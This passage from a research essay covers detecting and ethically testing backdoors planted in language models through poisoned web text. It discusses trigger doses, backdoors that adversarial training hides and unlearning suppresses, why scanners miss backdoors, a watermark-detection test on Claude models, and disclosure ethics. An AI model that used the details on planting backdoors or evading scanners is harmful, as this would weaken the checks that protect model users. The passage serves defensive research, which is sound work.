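| Collected | The site's own logs, which show which crawlers fetched the pages, and Common Crawl's public index | Crawlers that hide their names, and copies in purchased datasets |
| Kept after filtering | A presence canary on the same pages, and a run of the pages through published filters | Private filters, and a presence canary too rare to detect |
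| Learned | Several triggers planted at different doses | A requirement above the highest dose |
| Still active after post-training | The base and finished versions of the same model | Backdoors that the base model does not show |

The last row matters because a base model can show almost no sign of a backdoor that emerges later, as Hu and colleagues' base model did. Souly and colleagues add that testers cannot measure during pretraining whether a backdoor makes a model comply with harmful requests, because the model has not yet learned to refuse them. A backdoor that switches the output language can be measured earlier, which is one reason they chose it for their Pythia experiments.

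Post-training can also leave a backdoor in place but make it harder to find. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite Hubinger and colleagues, who found that adversarial training (training on inputs designed to provoke the bad behaviour) had this effect, and warn that an attacker could train a backdoor to ignore strings that only resemble its trigger. A tester who tries fragments of a suspected trigger should therefore also try the exact string.

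A company might even remove a backdoor it doesn't know about. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, 2026) studied eight harmless backdoors in six open models. They trained each model to ignore one trigger at a time, with about 200 examples in which ordinary text followed the trigger. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the trigger for German also suppressed the one for French, as did removing triggers that switched the text to capitals or to lower case. The same amount of training on clean text left the backdoors intact. Backdoors that produced a fixed sentence stayed at nearly full strength when the team removed other kinds. If a company has trained away one language trigger, its model could therefore test negative for another, even though both sets of poisoned documents were in its training data.

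#### Known backdoors as controls

Before relying on a negative result, the tester should run the same test on a positive control such as *Gaperon*, whose triggers came from pretraining. Its developers released versions of some models that were trained further on example conversations, so testers can check whether a method still works after that training. If a search method cannot find the French trigger in these models, its failure to find a trigger in a company's model is very weak evidence that the model has no trigger of that kind.

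Some methods would probably fail this check. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* reports that classifiers trained to recognise a language from a model's activations did not detect the French trigger in the middle layers. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* examined attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Three to six of the ten heads that mattered most for a trigger were also among the ten that mattered most for ordinary French or German. A method that looks for unusual activity could miss a backdoor that works mostly through normal parts of the model.

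A control model is useful only if it responds to its trigger, and training on poison doesn't guarantee that. *Apertus* (2025), which describes an open multilingual model, reports that the model's developers added 50 conversations to the pretraining data, each twice, in which a made-up code led to a reply in German. They wanted to find out whether so little poison would survive post-training. The total of 100 samples is the dose at which Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor failed. If a scanner finds nothing in this model, the scanner may be weak or the model may have no working backdoor, so testers should first try the known code.

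For open-weight models, testers can build a closer control by planting a backdoor in a copy of the suspect model. Bouger and colleagues needed roughly 500 examples per backdoor. The copy has the same tokenizer and architecture as the original, but its backdoor is probably easier to find than one planted by old web pages.

### A watermark test that went silent

The clearest warning against treating a negative result as proof of absence comes from a test for text watermarks, which are hidden statistical patterns in a model's choice of words. Anthropic says that Claude models released after 2 August 2026 carry a version of SynthID-Text, a published watermarking method. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) could therefore try a published detection test on a commercial model whose developer says it is watermarked. Backdoor testers almost never have such a statement to check their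 results against.

SynthID-Text uses secret keys and the few tokens before each word to favour some words over others, so it favours the same words whenever those tokens are the same. The test prompts the model to complete a sentence with one of four words. The sentence has ten possible openings, such as "I ate", each followed by one of nine strings of digits. If the digits shift the choice of word in the same way after every opening, the model probably has a watermark.

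The test worked on a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B. It gave a score of 9 with the watermark (p = 0.0005) and 1 without it (p = 1). In September 2026, Desyatirikov ran the test on Claude Fable 5.1 in ten configurations and detected nothing. One configuration was uninformative because the model nearly always chose the same word.

One line of code could explain the failure. SynthID-Text leaves a word unmarked if the tokens before it have already occurred in the text. The reference version counts only text the model has written, but Desyatirikov changed it to count the user's prompt as well. With that change, the model's choice of word carries no mark, because the test's prompt contains the digits and the model is copying a string that has already occurred. The score fell to 1, the same as for a model with no watermark, although the watermark was still active elsewhere. Collecting more answers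 would not help. Outsiders don't know whether Claude works this way.

Desyatirikov then redesigned the test so that the model had to copy a forty-digit number, leaving out the spaces between its digits. How often Fable chose its favourite word now varied by 57 percentage points depending on the digits. The variation was 7 points for Haiku 4.5 and 12 for Sonnet 5, which Anthropic did not list as watermarked at the time. But Fable refused 44% of the requests, and refused some digit strings more than others. This broke a condition that Desyatirikov had set in advance, so the planned verdict was inconclusive. Qwen3-8B, an open model without a watermark, varied by 59 points, so a large shift does not prove a watermark.

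By November, Anthropic listed Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5 as watermarked too, and Desyatirikov repeated the test. Sonnet 5 had risen from 12 to 47 points on identical prompts, with a pattern close to Fable's. Haiku 4.5 still met the rule for showing no shift, even though the improved test responded to other watermarked Claude models.

A backdoor test could also fail for reasons the tester can't see. The company's software might put its own instructions ahead of the user's message or remove strange strings before the model reads them, so the tester would see only an ordinary answer. Desyatirikov's most persuasive evidence came from comparing one model before and after Anthropic listed it as marked. A canary experimenter can approximate this by sending the same prompts to a company's last model trained before publication and its first model trained afterwards. This comparison is weaker because successive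 models differ in many other ways.

A backdoor test has also performed much worse outside its developers' experiments. ICLScan looks for models that learn a second backdoor unusually easily from examples in the prompt. According to Hasan and Hossain, it had near-perfect precision and recall in its developers' experiments. When Bullwinkel and colleagues tried it on 36 models they had backdoored themselves, it detected 13, and only when they gave it the planted sentence. Their own scanner detected 31 of the 36.

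### Three calculations

#### Eight silent developers

Suppose that an experimenter plants a conditional canary and none of eight developers' models responds. If each developer had the same probability *r* of ending up with the backdoor, independently of the others, the chance of eight silent models would be (1 − *r*)⁸. This falls to 5% when

*r* = 1 − 0.05^(1/8) ≈ 0.31.

If tests of eight models from different developers find no backdoor, the true rate of backdoored models could still be as high as about 31%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 5% would take negative results from 59 independent developers, far more than there are leading companies.

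The limit is weaker still because the developers are not independent. In the opening section's example of a shared crawl, each developer's rate is 40%, above the supposed limit, yet all eight models would test negative about half the time because the crawl misses the text that often. If all eight outcomes depend entirely on one shared event, the eight models amount to a single observation, and the limit rises to 95%.

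The calculation also assumes that the test never misses a backdoor. If it finds 88% of them, the limit for independent developers rises from 31% to about 35%. If it finds fewer than 31%, negative results from eight models set no limit.

#### Thirteen clean models

The same formula gives the 21% limit on false alarms for Microsoft's scanner, which raised none on 13 clean models:

1 − 0.05^(1/13) ≈ 0.21.

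Testing more clean models can lower this limit, and clean models are much easier to obtain than new frontier developers. The limit would be 5% with no false alarms on 59 models, and 1% with none on 299. The models should come from different families, since ten fine-tuned copies of one model may all react to the same harmless phrase.

#### A clean scan after a 5% suspicion

A clean scan should lower a searcher's suspicion, but by how much depends on the share of backdoors the method finds. Suppose the searcher starts with a 5% suspicion that a model has a backdoor. If the method finds a fraction *s* of backdoors and never raises a false alarm, the suspicion after a clean scan is

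0.05 × (1 − *s*) / (0.05 × (1 − *s*) + 0.95).

| Share of backdoors found | Source of the figure | Suspicion after a clean scan |
|---|---|---|
| 88% | Microsoft's scanner, on one fixed-response backdoor in 41 models | 0.6% |
| 83% | Hasan and Hossain's loop, with all 20 starting prompts (five of six models) | 0.9% |
| 19% | The same loop, with one starting prompt | 4% |
| 0% | Lamerton and Roger's questions, when the auditor did not know the politician's name | 5% |

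The 88% detection rate is an average over model families. The scanner found all 12 backdoors in one family of small Microsoft models but only four of six in another small model. At that lower rate, a clean scan would leave a 1.7% chance that the model has a backdoor. The detection rate for backdoors planted through web pages rather than fine-tuning is unknown and could be close to zero, in which case a clean scan would barely change the searcher's suspicion.

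The false-alarm rate matters little when a scan finds nothing, but a great deal when it reports a backdoor. If the 88% scanner never raised false alarms, a positive result would prove there was a backdoor. If its false-alarm rate were 21%, the highest rate consistent with the 13 clean models, a positive result would raise the probability of a backdoor from 5% to only about 18%. If it had raised no false alarms on 299 clean models, a positive result would raise that probability to at least 82%.

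## The ethics of each design

A planted canary can test every step at a real company, but it is the only one of the three designs that puts new text in front of people who never agreed to take part. Whether researchers should use it depends on how much harm the text can do and whether a less intrusive method could answer the same question.

*The Menlo Report* (Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues, 2012) offers a framework for judging this. The US Department of Homeland Security funded it, and it adapts principles written for medical and behavioural research to studies of computer systems. There are four:

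- **Respect for persons.** People take part voluntarily and with informed consent, and researchers also respect those who are not the target of a study but feel its effects.
- **Beneficence.** Researchers avoid doing harm and weigh the likely benefits against the likely harms.
- **Justice.** Benefits and burdens fall fairly on different people.
- **Respect for law and public interest.** Researchers check the law, are open about their methods and results, and answer for their actions.

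US rules define a human subject as a living person about whom a researcher collects data. A canary experiment collects data about a model, so it may have no human subjects, even if thousands of people read the planted page or get a strange answer from a chatbot. *The Menlo Report* therefore proposes judging research by its potential to harm people, whether or not they are subjects.

### The case for planting text in public

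Planting poisoned text on the web is the only way for outsiders to learn how many companies' models would pick up the same trigger from the same pages, unless the companies run a shared test and publish the results. Everyone who uses those models would benefit from knowing.

The harm can also be very small. A thousand pages, each containing a random string, would make up 0.00005% of one Common Crawl release. Programmers already post huge numbers of random-looking hashes, and nobody forms a false belief from reading one. A conditional canary with a nonsense trigger and a harmless sentence is nearly as safe, because a user would have to type the trigger to see the sentence. Even an invented fact, such as Heritage Pie, can be almost harmless if nobody would act on it.

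Companies also have a weak claim to be consulted. They collect web pages without asking the people who wrote them, so they can hardly insist on being asked what those people should write. But this argument doesn't apply to the people who use the companies' chatbots, because they decided neither what to write on the pages nor whether to collect them.

### The case against

An experimenter can delete a page but not the copies others have made of it. *Gaperon*'s English web text came from a collection covering 99 Common Crawl releases, so a page that Common Crawl captured once can end up in training data years after its author removed it. Deleting the page also doesn't affect a model that has already learned the text.

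Invented facts can also mislead readers and other researchers, as the bixonimania hoax did when a peer-reviewed article cited it.

Many small experiments could together do damage that no single one does, though the total number of planted pages is not the main concern. If 500 research groups each planted 1,000 pages, the total would be only 0.025% of one Common Crawl release. But on a subject with only a few dozen real pages, one experiment could supply most of a model's training text on that subject. Conditional canaries create a different problem because each one that works is a real, though harmless, backdoor. Someone searching released models for attacks would also find these and have to work out which ones researchers had planted.

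Publishing a successful result could also help attackers, because it would show which companies' models learn from planted pages and roughly how many pages that takes. *The Menlo Report* warns that criminals use published research, and that the harm can outweigh the intended benefit.

The argument from necessity is also weaker for planting presence canaries than for planting conditional ones. A tester can use hashes that programmers have already posted instead of planting random strings, as Wei, Wang and Jia did with BLOOM. This works only on models that give token probabilities, and the tester can't choose how many copies of a hash are on the web. Conditional canaries have no such substitute, because the tester would need a known harmless trigger and response that are already on the web.

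### Expired domains and flawed patches

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) handled a similar problem in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. They studied ten image datasets distributed as lists of links, from which each user downloads the images. Anyone can buy an expired domain that appears in a list and decide what those users receive. The team bought six expired domains for each dataset and logged the requests to find out how often people still downloaded it.

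The domains returned a "not found" error to requests for images. Their home pages explained the study, gave an email address and offered to return the domain to its former owner, but nobody got in touch. The researchers promised to delete the logs after the study and let the domains expire. Their institution's ethics board classed the work as exempt. The researchers counted more than 800 downloads they could have poisoned, but tested an attack only on their own copy of a dataset.

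The people downloading the datasets lost nothing, because the expired addresses would have returned no images without the study either. A canary experiment cannot avoid affecting the developer, because it has to change a company's model in order to measure the change.

The team was stricter still with Wikipedia. Making malicious edits would have been the most accurate way to learn how quickly editors remove them, but the researchers considered that unethical and used the public edit history instead. From this less accurate measurement, they estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of the articles in an English Wikipedia snapshot if no other defences intervened. They also found that 22 of 35 Wikipedias in other languages would have been easier to poison. Planting text in a smaller language could therefore burden its speakers more, which is a reason under the principle of justice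 to keep canaries in English.

In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota ran an experiment in which they submitted deliberately flawed patches (proposed code changes) to Linux, the open-source operating system, under false identities, according to HotHardware's *Linux Technical Advisory Board Issues Findings On UMN's Shady Kernel Conundrum*. After more suspicious patches arrived in April 2021, the senior developer Greg Kroah-Hartman asked the community to stop accepting the university's contributions and to review its earlier ones.

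None of the deliberately flawed code reached the main version of Linux (TechRadar, *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches*). But the Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board had to re-examine 435 contributions, which would take more than 200 hours at half an hour each (Tom's Hardware, *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal*). The university's computer science department called the project "inappropriately designed" and apologised for the extra work (*Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings*, 2021). The board's recommendations included an internal review process for patches and a guide to best practices that it would write with researchers (*The TAB report on the UMN affair*).

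The Linux experiment did harm even though the flawed code did not get through. It took up the time of people who had not agreed to take part, and it cast suspicion on honest work from the same university. Experimenters can put a canary on their own website without anyone else's approval, but on Wikipedia, in a code project or on a preprint server, other people have to review the text or clean it up. *The Menlo Report* suggests that a platform's owner may be able to consent on behalf of its users when researchers cannot ask each of them. Without that consent, experimenters should use their own sites, although they then learn less about attacks that exploit other people's sites.

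### What each safeguard costs

The most important safeguard is to give the backdoor a harmless response, but this shows little about whether a harmful one would survive post-training. A trigger that no ordinary user would type adds protection, but Hu and colleagues found such triggers much less effective. If a nonsense word fails as a trigger, that is therefore weak evidence that ordinary text would fail too.

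Ethics review takes time, and independent researchers may not have a board to ask. A board that applies the narrow definition of a human subject may also approve the study without considering readers. Experimenters can address this by telling the board about everyone the text might reach, including readers, chatbot users and the people who run the host site.

A label on the page protects people who read it, but it also becomes part of the training text, and a filter might remove pages that mention a research study. An experimenter could measure this by putting the label in the text of half the pages and linking to it from the other half. If only the canaries on the second half reached a company's model, the label probably kept the others out. A label doesn't protect people who see the invention quoted without it.

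A sealed advance statement is the easiest safeguard. Before publishing any of the texts, the experimenter writes a file listing the planted texts, the unpublished candidates, the sites, the number of copies and the planned analysis, then publishes the file's hash so that anyone can later check that the file has not changed. The experimenter can also use the statement to prove that the text was part of a study.

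While the file is sealed, though, it does not help someone who finds the trigger and suspects an attack. The experimenter could publish a hash of each trigger in a public register, where a finder could check a suspicious string, but a company could use the same register to find the canaries. Suppose the triggers are random strings of 20 characters and the company has 15 trillion tokens of text, or about 60 trillion characters. It would have to check roughly one string per character, which would take 100 minutes at 10 billion ordinary hashes a second, a rate one graphics chip can manage. With a deliberately slow hash that takes one second per string, the finder would wait a second, while the company's search would take almost 2 million years on one machine.

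An end date limits the number of new copies but gives crawlers less time to find the pages. Archived copies remain, so taking the pages down does not undo the experiment. The experimenter should also keep paying for the domain. If it expires, a stranger could buy it and put anything at an address that datasets already list, a weakness Carlini and colleagues demonstrated.

### Disclosure and blind tests

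If an experimenter tells a company which pages contain canaries, the company will probably remove those pages from its training data. That is responsible, but it ruins the test, because the experimenter no longer learns how the company's ordinary filters would treat an attacker's pages. If only some companies removed the pages, the backdoor could also appear not to transfer between developers' models.

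Telling the companies afterwards keeps the test blind, but by then the canary may already be in a model. This is acceptable only if the text could safely stay there for good, which is true of a random string but not of an unlabelled medical claim. Carlini and colleagues only observed, so they could warn Wikimedia researchers before publishing without affecting their measurements.

A general notice is one compromise. The experimenter tells every company that harmless marked text will appear on the web over the next two years, without saying where. Companies can then object or ask for limits. They might also tighten their filters during that time, though it would make little sense to discard much useful text to avoid a few harmless strings.

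To test a company's defences against hackers, senior managers sometimes authorise a simulated attack without warning the staff who are supposed to detect it. In a canary test, an executive or an embedded outside evaluator could likewise hold the list of canaries without telling the team that prepares the training data. The company could then agree or refuse without alerting the people whose work is being tested. But a test of eight developers would need eight agreements, and the companies with the weakest filters might be the least willing to sign. The chatbots' users would still have no say in whether the test went ahead.

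Another option is to disclose half of the canaries. On the day the pages go online, the experimenter gives every company the addresses of a randomly chosen half and seals the rest. The outcomes would then mean different things:

| Disclosed canaries | Sealed canaries | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | Present | The company acted on the warning, but its ordinary filters missed the other pages |
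| Present | Present | The company did not act on the warning, or acted too late |
| Absent | Absent | The pages never reached training, or the company used the disclosed ones to find the rest |

The two halves should be on separate sites, so that blocking one site does not remove both.

### Releasing poisoned models and effective poisons

Researchers who rebuild a pipeline affect nobody else as long as the poisoned models and documents stay in the laboratory. Publishing these materials raises ethical questions because other researchers need them to check the results and test their defences, but attackers could use them too.

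*Gaperon*'s developers released all their poisoned models so that others could study how models memorise triggers and develop ways to detect and remove them. The release is easy to defend because the triggers do nothing worse than switch an answer to French or German. The developers also added 130 invented facts to the pretraining data for later research on misinformation, so a user might get a false answer without typing any trigger. They disclosed all of this, but someone who fine-tunes a *Gaperon* model and publishes it under another name may not pass the warning on. The developers also say they have not comprehensively evaluated the models' safety.

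Hu and colleagues had much more reason to be cautious. Their models run a command that downloads a script from a fixed web address, so whoever controlled that address could attack anyone who used one of the models as an agent. Their paper links to public code and prints a few sample documents, but it announces no release of the model weights and doesn't explain why. Keeping the weights private protects users but prevents scanner developers from testing their tools on these backdoors. The public code could help an attacker if it includes the programs that write the poisoned text.

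The paper recommends controlling where training data comes from and checking an agent's commands before they run. These defences are an argument for publishing the findings, because companies would have less reason to adopt them if researchers had kept the attack secret.

In a transfer experiment, other teams need exactly the same documents. Sharing them is reasonable if the payload is harmless, but crawlers can collect files from a public code repository, so the researchers could plant their poison on the web by accident. Putting the documents in an encrypted archive, with the password printed beside it, would keep them out of ordinary crawls while still letting people open them. If the payload is harmful, the researchers could share the documents privately with teams they have checked, though this would slow independent replication.

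Harmful poisoned weights could go to the same teams, along with a clean twin for comparison, under an agreement not to pass them on.

### Reporting a trigger that several companies share

Searching a model's weights on a private computer adds nothing to the web and involves no company's servers, though the model's licence still applies. Searching a closed model can take thousands of unusual prompts. Terms of service commonly restrict automated use, and a company can close a tester's account for breaking them. Canary experimenters face the same problem when they query closed models. *The Menlo Report* recommends legal due diligence but notes that the law and the public interest can conflict. A tester who asks for permission avoids the legal risk but gives the company a chance to refuse or to watch the test. Jane Street avoided the problem in its challenge by inviting the public to search its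 models.

Anyone who finds a likely trigger should test it only where the model cannot do damage, for example on an isolated computer if the model runs commands. They should also test it on clean models and look for it in any register of researchers' canaries, because a false report could send several companies through the kind of review that the Linux maintainers had to carry out.

If the trigger works on models from several companies, the searcher should tell them all at once and set one publication date. If company A learned of it first and announced a fix, attackers could use the trigger on company B's customers. But telling more companies makes a leak more likely. If each of five companies had a 10% chance of leaking the trigger before the agreed date, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. The searcher should therefore keep the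 waiting period short and give the trigger only to people who need it.

Carlini and colleagues' disclosure is a useful model because they also had to report one flaw to many parties. They contacted the maintainers of every affected dataset and suggested adding a hash of each image so that users could detect changed files. Six datasets now include these hashes. The team also added a hash-checking option to the download tool that made about three quarters of the requests they had logged. Users of datasets whose maintainers did nothing could then protect themselves too, provided they had correct hashes to check against. For a backdoor that came from web pages, the equivalent would be to report the pages to Common Crawl and the maintainers of open corpora as well as to the companies.

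Disclosure does not guarantee a fix. Three new datasets appeared without hashes after the paper first appeared. Hashes also have a drawback, since even a harmless change to an image makes it fail the hash check. In one dataset, only 1.1 million of the 2.9 million images still online matched their original hashes.

Removing a backdoor can also be difficult. A company can quickly block a rare string before it reaches its model, but Hu and colleagues point out that blocking ordinary file paths would make an agent less useful. The company would then have to check the agent's actions or retrain the model. A company can't repair copies of the weights that people have already downloaded. Those people need a warning, but publishing the trigger would also tell attackers what to type. For a long random trigger, researchers could release a program that recognises its hash and blocks it without revealing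 the string.

The company may also have planted the trigger itself, for example to identify copies of its model, so a searcher who reports only to the company could be relying on the party responsible. Sending the same report to a government AI security institute, or to a centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, gives someone outside the company a record of it.

### The designs compared

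Before planting any text online, researchers should rebuild pipelines with harmless payloads and search released models, since neither method exposes uninformed readers to new text. A conditional canary with a random trigger is justifiable on the experimenter's own site if the sealed statement, the label and the end date are in place. Researchers should not plant unlabelled, made-up claims about health or safety, however valuable the result.

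| Design | Harm | Consent | Reversibility | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding pipelines in the open | Almost none while everything stays in the laboratory | Needed from nobody outside until release, when users need a clear warning | Complete until release, after which copies spread | Code, documents and weights may help attackers |
| Planting random strings or harmless triggers | Very small, but may confuse people searching for real backdoors | Possible from hosts and some companies, impractical from readers and chatbot users | Pages can come down, but archives and trained models keep the text | Results may show attackers which companies are vulnerable and at what dose |
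| Planting invented facts | Ranges from trivial to dangerous, depending on the subject | As for random strings, and readers may not know they are part of a test | Worse than for random strings, because other people repeat the claims | As for random strings, and others may exploit the false claim |
| Searching released models | Little, if the tester isolates models that can act | May be needed from the company for closed models | Nothing to undo except stored queries | Publishing a real trigger exposes users of every affected model |
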